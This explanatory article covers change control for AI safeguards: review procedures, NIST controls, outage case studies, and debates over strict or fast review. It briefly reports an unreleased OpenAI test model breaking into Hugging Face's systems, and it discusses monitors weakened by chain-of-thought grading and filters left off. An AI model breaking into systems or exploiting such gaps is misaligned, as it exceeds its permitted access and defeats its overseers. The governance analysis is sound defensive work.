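# Change control for AI safeguards: who reviews changes to controls, permissions and review rules

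## What is change control, and what counts as a safeguard of an AI system?

Change control is the procedure an organisation uses to propose, assess, approve, test, release and record changes to a system. It is meant to ensure that when someone alters a working system, someone else knows what changed, why, and how to undo it. Companies have long applied it to servers and payment software. It now matters for AI systems too, because developers often change the safeguards around them.

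A safeguard is anything that limits, checks or records what an AI system does. The need for safeguards is clearest with an AI agent, a language model connected to tools that let it run code, send messages or spend money. Some of an agent's safeguards are code, some are models, and some are documents. A company that reviews every line of code may not routinely review the models and documents. For example, prompt changes at AI companies have gone live without review.

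### The layers of safeguards

The table lists the safeguards of a typical deployed agent, from the model outwards. The entries on people and speed roughly describe common practice in software companies, which differs from firm to firm.

| Layer | What it does | Who can usually change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Makes the model tend to refuse, ask or comply | Research teams that train the model | Weeks to months |
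| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the user's message | Product engineers, and customers who build on the model | Minutes |
| Classifiers | Read inputs or outputs and flag or block those of a given kind | Safety teams | Minutes for a threshold, weeks for retraining |
| Tool permissions | Fix which actions the agent may take, and up to what amount | Developers, customers' administrators, sometimes users | Seconds to minutes |
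| Network limits | Fix which machines and sites the agent can reach | Infrastructure and security engineers | Minutes to hours |
| Monitors | Watch the agent's actions and raise an alarm or stop it | Security and safety staff | Minutes to days |
| Release tests | Hold back a version that fails them | Evaluation and engineering teams | Hours to days |
| Review procedures | Fix whose approval a change or release needs | Managers and heads of security | Days to weeks |
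| Safety framework | Sets out which risks the developer tests for and which safeguards each level of risk requires | Company leadership | Months |

Safeguards at OpenAI take effect at very different speeds. On 29 October 2026, the company revised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, but acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Rewriting a document takes far less time than retraining a model. OpenAI has also built a central stop switch for its research systems that halts further model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

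In the summer of 2026, OpenAI changed its network limits and monitors before it had finished rewriting its safety framework. In July an unreleased OpenAI model under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August OpenAI was applying stricter measures to its stronger models, including isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and additional monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 18 August OpenAI was still rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which safeguards a model of a given capability needs. The stricter measures were tightening changes, which let a system do less than before, whereas loosening changes let it do more.

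Developers stack the layers so that one can fail without disaster. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies on sandboxes (closed environments with restricted privileges) and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave. As a model gains wider access, the company relies more on trained behaviour and system-level controls. Reviewers therefore need to know the state of the other layers to judge a change to one. Opening a network route, for example, is riskier during training than when several other layers are in force. Separate changes can also add up to a larger risk, since three teams may each loosen one layer because they expect the other two to hold.

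Safety frameworks also bear on change control. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Later losing a safeguard that the reasoning relied on would surely be one of them. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision with the company's leadership. The group therefore has less power than a review board in the strict sense, which must approve a change before it goes ahead.

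### The steps of change control

The fullest public description of change control is in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue known as SP 800-53. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "control" to mean both technical safeguards and the procedures around them. It did not write the catalogue for AI agents. But when NIST asked for advice on securing them, the most common answer was to extend the existing catalogue and frameworks, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft were among the respondents who recommended this.

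The most relevant entries are CM-3, CM-4 and CM-5, where CM stands for configuration management. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, gives their current wording in *Configuration Management (CM)*. That wording is the same as in the 2020 edition, and NIST's last numbered release, in August 2025, did not change it.

CM-3, configuration change control, sets out seven duties. An organisation must:

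- determine and document which types of change fall under the procedure;
- review each proposed change of those types and approve or reject it, with explicit regard to its effect on security and privacy;
- document the decision;
- implement the approved changes;
- keep records of them for a set period;
- monitor and review the activity around them;
- coordinate all this through a designated body, such as a Change Advisory Board, which meets at set intervals or when set conditions arise.

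The other duties depend on the first, because NIST lets each organisation decide which changes count. If an organisation's list covers code and servers but omits system prompts, someone can edit a prompt without approval and the organisation will still have followed its own procedure. In its commentary, NIST interprets the scope broadly, including operational procedures, configuration settings, and unscheduled or unauthorised changes.

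CM-4, impact analysis, requires the organisation to work out how a change could affect security and privacy before making it. People with security or privacy responsibilities do the analysis, and they need the skill to see how a change in one place might affect a safeguard in another. An enhancement, CM-4(2), requires the organisation to verify after the change that the affected controls are in place, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. This goes further than checking that the new feature works. After a change to an agent's payment code, for example, the team must check the spending limit, the alarm and the log again, even if nobody meant to change them.

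CM-5 requires an organisation to define, document, approve and enforce access restrictions so that only qualified and authorised people can start a change. Its enhancement on dual authorisation, or two-person control, requires two qualified people to approve and implement any change to components that the organisation selects. Both must be able to tell whether the change about to go live correctly implements what the reviewers approved. NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. Dual authorisation remains optional in practice. FedRAMP sets baselines of the controls it expects of cloud providers. It includes CM-5 in the Class B, C and D baselines, and CM-3 and CM-4(2) in Classes C and D, but it doesn't include dual authorisation in any of them.

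These entries rest on an older principle, separation of duties, which SP 800-53 lists as AC-5. Under it, no single person should control enough of a process to abuse it alone. NIST's example is that the staff who administer access permissions should not also administer the audit of those permissions. In change control, the person who requests a change should not also judge its risk, approve it, release it and keep the record. This separation protects against honest mistakes as well as malice, because a second person does not start from the requester's assumptions.

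NIST has slowly begun to adapt the catalogue to AI. In a draft outline for predictive AI (models that forecast or score), NIST (2026) warns that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior", whereas ordinary IT usually treats a small edit as a small risk. The draft also widens the impact analysis to cover data pipelines and machine-learning libraries. It works out CM-4 in detail but only names CM-3 and CM-5 as proposed additions. Versions for AI agents were still only planned as of 20 October 2026, according to the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*.

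### Standard, normal and emergency changes

No organisation can put every change through the full procedure, so most sort changes into classes. The usual scheme comes from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services.

A standard change is low-risk, routine and approved in advance. Atlassian's *ITSM for high-velocity teams* explains that the process has already been assessed and approved, so each repetition need not be. ServiceNow's *Change types*, the manual for a widely used change-management product, adds that the change must be frequent, have repeatable steps and have a history of success. Standard changes skip both approval by colleagues and authorisation by the board.

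Each normal change is assessed and authorised individually, and riskier changes get more assessment. *Change Enablement*, Metro State University's guide to ITIL, notes that the framework encourages organisations to let colleagues or automated tests authorise changes where they can, and to keep the board as an expert adviser on high-impact changes.

An emergency change cannot wait for full review, typically because it is needed to end a major incident, so the organisation releases it first and reviews it afterwards. The emergency category is easy to overuse, and Metro State's *Change Management* lists a high number of emergency changes among the signs of poor change management.

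The weak point is how changes are sorted into classes, because a change's class determines how much review it gets. In many organisations, the person filing the request picks the class.

### Exemption, waiver, emergency change and reclassification

A safeguard can be changed without full prior review in four ways, which are easy to confuse because their immediate result is the same.

An exemption is a decision that a rule or review does not apply to a particular change, release, user or environment. One example is "Internal test systems do not need board approval." An exemption is standing if it stays in force until someone ends it.

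A waiver permits a departure from a rule that still applies. SP 800-53 has no entry under that name, but it has similar provisions. CM-6 requires organisations to identify, document and approve deviations from their established settings. CM-7(8), which covers program code from untrusted sources, allows exceptions only for compelling operational needs and with the approval of the official who authorises the system. A waiver handled this way leaves a name and a reason on file, while an exemption may leave neither because the rule requires no paperwork for changes outside it.

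An emergency change postpones review instead of removing it. If the later review never takes place, the emergency has worked as an exemption.

Reclassification moves a change into a class that gets lighter review, usually by describing the change as minor. It is the hardest of the four to find afterwards because nobody sets a rule aside. Refactors, which are rewrites of code meant to change its structure but not its behaviour, are especially prone to reclassification because they seem to need little review. A refactor can still drop a check, and tests can miss the omission.

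### One change from request to record

Suppose a company's AI agent orders office supplies. It may spend up to $100 per purchase and make up to 20 purchases a day, and anything more expensive goes to a manager. An alarm sounds if the agent spends more than $1,500 in a day. The purchasing team wants to raise the per-purchase limit to $1,000.

1. The team files a request that states the old value, the new value and the reason. The change can escape here, before the procedure begins: if the company's list of controlled changes leaves out settings, someone simply edits the number.

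2. Someone assigns a class. Raising a limit tenfold should be a normal change. But the team may have adjusted the limit many times by $10 or $20, and it can cite that history to file the request as standard. The history is real, though it belongs to a different kind of change.

3. A person with security responsibilities analyses the impact. The most the agent can spend in a day rises from $2,000 to $20,000. Managers will no longer see purchases between $100 and $1,000, so the edit to a permission also removes a human approval. And two large orders can now set off the alarm, which means that someone will soon ask to raise the alarm threshold as well. None of this is visible in the edit itself, which adds one zero.

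4. Someone other than the requester approves the change, rejects it or asks for a smaller one. A waiver could enter at this point, for example permission to go ahead without the impact analysis because a large order is due on Friday.

5. The team tests the change on a separate copy of the system. A purchase of $900 should go through, and one of $1,001 should not. The second is a negative test, one that passes only if the system refuses a forbidden action. With the first test alone, a mistake that removed the limit altogether would pass.

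6. Two people release the change, if the company uses dual authorisation. If it does not, and if several engineers can edit the live system, any of them could have skipped the first five steps. A manager could also have declared an emergency, perhaps because the agent had stalled on an urgent repair order, and left the review for later.

7. The team verifies the safeguards on the live system, as CM-4(2) requires. It confirms that the agent cannot exceed $1,000, that the alarm still reaches someone and that the log records the new purchases.

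8. The company keeps the record and returns to it. If the higher limit was meant for one busy month, this is the step at which someone should lower it again, and a limit with no end date on file will probably stay where it is.

SP 800-53 gives the order of these steps but leaves three matters to the organisation. The first is how much review a change needs. CM-3 would treat a cut from $1,000 to $100 the same way as the rise from $100 to $1,000, although the two carry different risks. The second is who may decide that a change needs less review or none, and whether that can be the person who wants the change. The third is what the tests miss, because CM-4(2) requires proof that a safeguard still works but does not specify what counts as proof.

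## Should a change to a safeguard get the same review as other changes, a stricter one or a lighter one?

Engineers and safety researchers disagree about how closely a company should review a change that affects a safeguard. Some want the same procedure for every change, some want extra scrutiny for safeguards, and some want companies to update safeguards faster than ordinary software to keep up with attackers.

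### One procedure for every change

Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other firms' websites, came to favour a single procedure for software and configuration changes after two outages. On 18 November 2025 its network failed for about two hours and ten minutes, and on 5 December it stopped serving 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) traces both outages to configuration changes that the company had sent to data centres in hundreds of cities at once. The company released new software in stages, first to employees, then to free customers, then to growing shares of the rest, and the system automatically reversed the release if something looked wrong. Configuration changes skipped these stages, although a wrong setting could also take down the network.

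The best argument for a single procedure is that nobody has to decide what counts as a safeguard, which is harder than it seems. In the example of the purchasing agent, an edit to a spending limit also removed a human approval. A company that reviews safeguard changes separately has to spot such edits first, and any it misses get ordinary review or none.

A single procedure also stays quick because it is used constantly. Cloudflare has since moved most of its internal configuration changes to staged release through a shared tool. Before that, staged release took each team considerable work, and coverage was patchy. One part of the network now has more than 50 staged releases in a week. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has taken a similar step with prompts. The Decoder reported that a system prompt edit in April 2026 made Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, worse at coding,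 and that the company then promised that every system prompt change would have to pass a broad set of tests for each model.

Equal review can miss a safeguard's failure because it checks for the same faults as in any other change. Cloudflare's teams choose the measurements that stop a release, and a typical one is the error rate, which rises when a service breaks. A bot filter that let every bot through would cause no errors. Cloudflare has also set its bot filter to fail open, letting traffic through unchecked, if neither the new settings nor the old ones will load. That is sensible for a company whose customers fear downtime more than bots, but a release process built to keep websites running could pass a change that disabled the filter. Equal review therefore needs a test of the safeguard itself, and adding one accepts part of the argument for stricter review.

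### Stricter review for safeguards

Users complain when a feature breaks, but a broken safeguard can go unreported because the people who benefit from the failure have no reason to report it and everyone else sees a system that works, perhaps better than before.

Anthropic had a fault of this kind in its biology filters, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. It first deployed models with these filters in May 2025. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. A flag intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, which removed the record in which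 someone might have found the fault. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model, and staff read the 62 flagged conversations that deliberate testing could not explain. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company now thinks it more likely that similar faults exist elsewhere.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues for more care in training. Developers can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs that it intends to misbehave. This works less well if training rewards reasoning that looks good, so developers try to keep the chain of thought away from whatever grades the model. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes errors that exposed several models' chains of thought to grading anyway. The author, writing from outside Anthropic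 and calling the estimates speculation, guesses that noticing the main error would have taken a few person-hours, and that a fairly reliable process to prevent such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Ordinary bugs have no one looking for them to exploit, but the post warns that a more capable model could exploit a monitor that misses even a small share of important traffic.

Stricter review of changes would not have caught every problem here. The contractor gap had existed since the safeguard was introduced, and Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not cover the feedback platforms. A board could have approved every edit to the classifier without asking which traffic bypassed it.

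### Lighter or automated review

While a fix to a safeguard waits for review, attackers can keep using the weakness it is meant to close. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, on 9 June 2026. Three weeks later, it had trained a new classifier against a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use that technique. For the most severe bypasses, the company proposes to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

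Supporters of lighter review also doubt that human approval adds much. A reviewer who approves every request delays changes without stopping any, and engineers may take less care if they expect someone else to check. The next section covers surveys of software teams that give this view some support.

Automated checks can cover far more than people have time to read. OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when training exposes chains of thought to grading, scanned past runs with it, and found that some had this problem, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Cloudflare has AI reviewers compare all its code with a set of engineering rules, and a suspected breach triggers an extra manual review, so people spend their time on the changes most likely to be wrong.

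But releasing safeguard changes quickly has also led to outages. Both Cloudflare outages began with updates to security tools, as did the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. One of the Cloudflare updates was an automatic refresh of the classifier that detects bots. The other was part of a rush to protect customers from a vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare now considers near-instant release useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". Anthropic promises immediate action only against the worst bypasses.

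### What a review is worth

A rough calculation helps to show what separates the three positions. Reviewing a change before release pays when

r × p × h × T > c

Here p is the chance that the change weakens the safeguard, and r is the share of such faults that review catches. h is the harm per day while a fault lasts, T is the number of days until someone notices the fault anyway, and c is the cost of the review. The table shows the value of a review if p is 2% and h is $1,000. These figures are illustrative.

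| Days until someone notices anyway (T) | Review catches half of all faults (r = 0.5) | Review catches one in twenty (r = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $1 |
| 30 | $300 | $30 |
| 300 | $3,000 | $300 |

If either review costs $200 in staff time, the better review pays for itself when a fault would otherwise stay hidden for more than 20 days, and the worse one when it would stay hidden for more than 200 days. Neither is worth the money for a broken checkout button, which customers would report within hours.

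When a change closes a hole, delaying it adds a cost. If the hole does g dollars of harm a day and the review takes D days, the delay costs g × D, so review is worthwhile only when r × p × h × T exceeds c + g × D. If the hole costs $1,000 a day, the $3,000 review from the table can last 2.8 days before it does more harm than good. At $10,000 a day, that limit falls to less than seven hours.

A company can also release the change first and review it afterwards. A review that ends D days after release catches the same faults D days later, so it loses r × p × h × D of its value ($10 per day in this example), but there is no cost of waiting. Review before release is better only if r × p × h is greater than g. This will rarely be true of an urgent fix, but it is always true of a change that closes no hole. The comparison assumes that the later review happens and that a fault does its damage evenly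 over time rather than all on the first day.

The least certain number is h. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) endorses an estimate that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected losses. If we take $100 billion as a low figure, a lapse in a biology filter that raised the annual chance by one in a million would cost about $27,000 a day in expected losses, or roughly $9 million over eleven months. A review with r × p of 1% would then be worth $90,000, enough to pay for Redwood's couple of person-weeks. If the lapse raised the chance by one in a billion instead, the review would be worth $90, and nobody can say with confidence which increase is closer to the truth.

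### Where the positions part

The disagreement is mostly about T, about r and about whether anyone can reliably sort changes in advance.

T varies widely, and users shorten it less than one might expect. Anthropic made the harmful edit to the Claude Code prompt on 16 April and reversed it on 20 April. But the edit was one of three changes with overlapping effects. Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, and at first it could not reproduce the problems through its own use of the tool or its tests. Those weeks are still short compared with the eleven months of the contractor gap. Published cases are a poor guide to the average T, because companies seldom write reports about a safeguard fault that someone caught the same afternoon, and nobody can write about faults that are still hidden.

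A reviewer who reads a small sample is likely to catch a common fault but can easily miss a rare one. Redwood suggests that someone reading 100 random samples of what the grader saw would probably have caught the chain-of-thought error, which it put at about 8% of training episodes. Anthropic's later estimates, quoted by thezvi, were 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. A random sample of 100 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one affected episode at the 5.1% rate, but only about an 18% chance at 0.2%. For rare faults, an automated scan of every episode therefore has a clear advantage over a person reading a small sample. The person must also know that a chain of thought should not be there, and Redwood suspects that miscommunication about this was part of the problem.

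Anyone who wants stricter or lighter review for some changes still has to say which ones, a question that doesn't arise if every change gets the same review.

### Strict review for loosening, a fast route for tightening

One compromise is to require strict review before a change that loosens a safeguard takes effect, but to let a change that tightens one take effect immediately and review it afterwards. The calculation gives this some support, since a tightening change is more likely than a loosening one to fix a weakness and less likely to create one.

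US nuclear regulation has long based the review of a security plan change on whether it would weaken the plan. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule *Change to physical security and safeguards contingency plans* requires a licensed operator to get prior approval for any change that would decrease the plan's "safeguards effectiveness". The operator may make other changes without prior approval. At power plants, the operator reports these changes within two months and an inspector checks them later, according to NRC's *Security Plan Changes* (2024). For emergency plans, the federal regulations in the eCFR count additions, modifications and removals as changes.

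Operators have had difficulty deciding which changes decrease effectiveness. NRC's *Proposed Generic Communication; 10 CFR 50.54(p) Process for Changes to Security Plans* (1995) acknowledged "confusion and inconsistencies" in how operators applied the rule and offered screening questions. The operator asks whether a change would contradict a regulatory requirement, lower the overall level of security or alter a commitment unique to the site. Yet the changes that the NRC listed as acceptable without prior approval included cutting patrols to one every four hours and reducing the armed officers at an open vehicle gate from two to one, provided that a camera covered the gate. The 2024 procedure would let a site go from 15 armed responders to ten, the required minimum, if its own evaluation found no adverse effect.

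The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares a changed plan with the required level of protection, not with the previous plan. It therefore doesn't treat a reduction in protection as loosening if the plan still meets the requirements, though most people would. Operators can drop measures that went beyond the requirements, which makes them less reluctant to add such measures. But repeated changes could gradually reduce protection to the minimum, so the NRC wants inspectors to know about earlier changes and watch for a cumulative decline. An AI developer with no fixed minimum would have to compare each change with its current safeguards or write a minimum of its own.

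Tightening can also do harm. Anthropic's June classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. During the Cloudflare outages, the company's own access controls kept staff from the tools they needed to fix the network. Undoing a bad tightening change also means loosening a safeguard. If that required strict review, a company could block its customers in seconds but need a week to let them back in, and its engineers would soon avoid tightening anything. The fast route should therefore also cover a prompt return to the last approved state. thezvi makes a related point about risk thresholds, arguing that rules nobody may ever relax can never be strict to begin with, but that the bar for relaxing them should be much higher than it is now.

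It is not always obvious whether a change tightens or loosens a safeguard. The most common example is a change to a filter that also blocks legitimate use. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier and cut the number of biology requests it diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) presents this as a reduction in false positives, whereas The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* calls it loosening. The classifier could have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or it could be letting more of both through. To tell which happened, a reviewer needs the share of harmful requests that each version misses on the same test set. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but published no miss rate.

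A company can also change what its safeguards are intended to block. Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for the successor model, Fable 5.1, in part because users may now have the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. The earlier safeguards blocked such searches on purpose. The reduction therefore reflects both better accuracy and a more permissive policy, and these changes call for different reviews.

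Moving a monitor to another system can weaken it even if its rule stays the same. Suppose the purchasing agent's alarm moves to new software and the threshold stays at $1,500 a day. The new software may receive only some of the purchases, or send its alarms to a mailbox that nobody reads. The company should treat the move as loosening the safeguard until a test order has set off the alarm and someone has responded.

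Other changes loosen one safeguard and tighten another. The NRC allows improvements in one area to offset reductions elsewhere, as with the camera and the second officer. That offset is valid only while the camera stays in place, so reviewers also use the screening form to check whether an earlier commitment was offset by another measure and whether anyone has since weakened that measure. AI developers would need to track offsets too, because a later team may remove a monitor without knowing that it once justified a wider permission.

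In June 2026, after complaints, Anthropic made visible a set of safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in developing frontier language models, and it warned of more false positives as it refined the classifiers, Fortune (2026) reported. Visibility lets a wrongly blocked researcher object, but it may also help someone probing the safeguards learn when they are triggered.

In all these cases, reviewers have to work out whether the change tightens or loosens the safeguard, so the requester cannot settle this on a form beforehand. The fast route is safest when it covers only changes that plainly tighten a safeguard, such as lowering a spending limit or withdrawing a permission, and doubtful changes go to strict review. Strict review of a harmless change wastes some staff time and delays a release, but a loosening change that is mistaken for a tightening one can leave a safeguard weakened for months.

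## What does the record show about approval boards and fast routes for security updates?

Most of the evidence on approval boards and fast routes comes from general software operations. Surveys and regulatory records make it possible to compare teams that need a board's approval with teams that don't. Reports on four large outages describe what happened when a company sent out a protective or policy update by a faster route than the one it used for code.

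### Approval boards and delivery performance

The most cited evidence against boards comes from DORA, a research programme that now belongs to Google Cloud. For DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), almost 1,000 people who work in or near software teams answered a questionnaire. DORA measured delivery performance by four figures:

- how often the team releases changes;
- how long finished code takes to go live;
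- how long the team needs to restore service after an incident;
- what share of changes degrade the service and then need a fix.

A statistical procedure used the answers to sort respondents into four groups: elite (20%), high (23%), medium (44%) and low (12%). The typical low performer reported that 46–60% of changes failed, compared with 0–15% in each of the other groups.

DORA found that respondents whose organisation required an outside body, such as a board or a senior manager, to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. It looked for a link between formal approval and fewer failed changes and found no evidence of one. Respondents who knew exactly how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. DORA's explanation is that extra approvals slow a team down, so it releases larger batches of changes less often, and a large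 batch does more damage when it fails.

Earlier surveys gave a similar result. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* reports that the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which used DORA's data from 2014 to 2017, found that external approval was correlated with slower delivery and recovery but not with the share of changes that failed. One sentence in the 2019 report describes the earlier correlation with failure rates as negative, which would mean that approval boards were associated with fewer failures. This is probably a mistake, since it contradicts both the book and the surrounding text.

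Despite the figure of 2.6, more than two-thirds of the respondents with formal approval were not low performers, whatever share of all respondents they made up. If they made up half, about 17% of them and 7% of the others would have been low performers. The statistical link between approval and performance was also weaker than most of the others in DORA's model.

### What the survey cannot show

DORA's survey was cross-sectional. It questioned each person only once, so it can't show whether the boards or the poor performance came first. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after failed releases, so some of the boards may be a result of the failures. Other factors could also produce both the boards and the poor performance. For example, companies with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and they tend to have heavy procedures and tightly connected systems. DORA controlled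 for company size, industry and years of experience, but it lists no control for the age of the systems or the danger of the changes.

DORA's definition of performance partly explains the result. Two of its four measures are of speed, so a team that waits a week for a board has a longer lead time even if the board does excellent work. The finding on failed changes is therefore more useful for judging safeguards than the 2.6 figure, but it relies on respondents' own estimates of how often their changes fail. DORA also recruited through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and acknowledges that the sample probably leans towards organisations already familiar with its preferred methods.

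The main limitation of DORA's figures for AI safeguards is that they counted a change as failed only if it degraded the service and someone then had to repair it. The flag that switched off Anthropic's biology filters for contractors would have counted as a success for eleven months, because the service kept running and nobody made a repair. If a board was good at catching such faults, DORA's figures would not have shown that benefit.

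The survey also does not compare review with no review. DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team approve every change, with automated tests to catch what the colleague misses. Its current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 findings. It advises teams to flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny and lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake. It also recommends making the regular procedure fast enough for emergencies, which would remove one of the main reasons to bypass it.

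### A regulator's records of a million changes

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, had better data on failures because it used the firms' own records. Its *Implementing technology change* covers more than a million changes that a sample of firms made in 2019, and the FCA requested operational figures from 23 of those firms.

| Type of change | Share that led to an incident |
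|---|---|
| Major changes (about 68,000) | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes (over 33,000) | 1.5% |
| All changes | 1.6% |

Approval boards were one of the main controls on major changes. They approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes all year. The FCA questioned how much assurance such boards provide.

The boards may have been useful despite these figures. Suppose a board rejects ten of 100 major changes, and three of the 90 it approves cause incidents. If all ten rejected changes would have caused incidents, the board caught about three-quarters of the faulty changes. If the rejected changes were no more likely to cause incidents than the approved ones, it caught about a tenth. A board that rejects nothing may still prompt teams to improve their requests before the meeting.

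Firms send their most complex changes to boards, so the higher failure rate of major changes isn't evidence against boards either. Staff often make emergency changes in response to an incident that is already open, and they may record any new fault under that incident, so the low failure rate for emergency changes doesn't justify skipping review.

Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, as DORA would predict. But firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for over a year also did better, and those that relied most on DevOps, which DORA promotes, had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA drew no firm conclusion from that result because the sample was small. Forrester's *The New Change Management* likewise reports that sending every change to a board did not correlate with better availability or fewer failures, but that effective change management correlated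 strongly with availability. The evidence therefore weighs against having one committee vote on every change, but leaves room for independent review of the riskiest ones.

### Four updates that outran the checks on code

In each of the following outages, the company had a careful procedure for releasing code but sent the triggering update by a faster route.

| Outage | What the company sent | How it released code | What stood in the update's way | Reach |
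|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | New rules for detecting attacks | Tests, then its own staff, early adopters and other customers | An automatic validator | Over 8 million Windows machines |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | A policy on customers' quotas | Region by region | No staged release | Every region |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A data file for its bot detector | In stages, with automatic reversal | A size limit that crashed the software | The whole network |
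| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | A command to switch off a test tool | In stages, with automatic reversal | No staged release | About 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic |

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the software itself, but not on detection rules, which the company sent out separately to respond quickly to new attacks.

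The fault began in software that CrowdStrike released in February 2024. This version could apply a new type of rule with 21 fields, but its code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed, because every test rule and the first live rules accepted anything in the 21st field. On 19 July, a new rule required specific content in that field. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the validator passed the rule because it assumed the code would supply 21 values. When the software tried to read the missing 21st value, Windows crashed.

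CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes, too late for the machines that had already received it. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems kept restarting. By 29 July about 99% of the company's Windows installations were back online. When it builds the software, CrowdStrike now checks that the number of fields matches. It also tests each field with specific content, releases new rules in stages, and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

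At Google, the faulty code had also passed through the normal release procedure. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report. The code was part of a new quota check in Service Control, which checks whether requests to Google's cloud services are authorised and within quota. Google released the new check region by region from 29 May, but no existing policy triggered the faulty code, so it did not run during the release. On 12 June a policy with blank fields entered the policy database, which copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

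Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished disabling the faulty path within 40. Recovery in one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes because the many restarting programs overloaded the database. Google had not put the new code behind a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on a feature gradually. Google promised to require these flags for critical software and to roll out globally shared data in steps, even when the business wants it everywhere at once.

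Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that its outage of 18 November began with a change to database permissions. A query that built the bot detector's data file didn't specify which database to read. When the change made a second database visible, the query returned duplicate entries, and the file exceeded a limit of 200 traits. Normally about 60 were in use. Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually, but it sent the resulting file to its whole network every few minutes.

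The partial rollout made the fault harder to diagnose. Good and bad files alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers first suspected an attack. An automated test detected a problem within three minutes of the first errors on customers' traffic, but the team did not stop the bad files until almost three hours later. Core traffic was largely flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the failures began, although Cloudflare later said the outage lasted two hours and ten minutes.

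Cloudflare's first list of remedies included stricter checks on its own configuration files and more global kill switches, which turn off a feature everywhere at once. Seventeen days later, a global kill switch set off the next outage. Cloudflare was changing its firewall at the time to protect customers from the React vulnerability (Cloudflare, 2025). The change let the firewall inspect up to one megabyte of each request, up from 128 kilobytes, according to Converge Digest.

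That urgent security fix went through staged release without trouble, except that an internal test tool could not handle the larger size. Engineers switched the tool off through a system that reaches every machine within seconds. This step seemed to affect only the test tool, but it exposed a seven-year-old bug in Cloudflare's older traffic software and caused the outage, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (2025).

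By 1 May 2026, Cloudflare had finished the work that it says would have prevented both outages. The work included staged release for configuration changes and revised "break glass" procedures, which govern emergency access.

### Would a board have caught these faults?

An approval board would probably have missed at least three of the four faults. The CrowdStrike rule looked correct to anyone who did not know that the software supplied one value fewer than the rule needed. A reviewer of database permissions would have had to know about a query in Cloudflare's bot detector to stop the November change, and the bug behind Cloudflare's December outage had gone unnoticed for seven years. Someone reading Google's policy might have spotted the blank fields, but an automatic check for blanks would have taken less effort and been more reliable.

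Updates can also be too frequent for a board to vote on each one. A system that generates a new version of a file every five minutes creates 288 a day. The board could instead approve the program that produces the file and the limits on its contents, and leave the individual versions to automatic checks.

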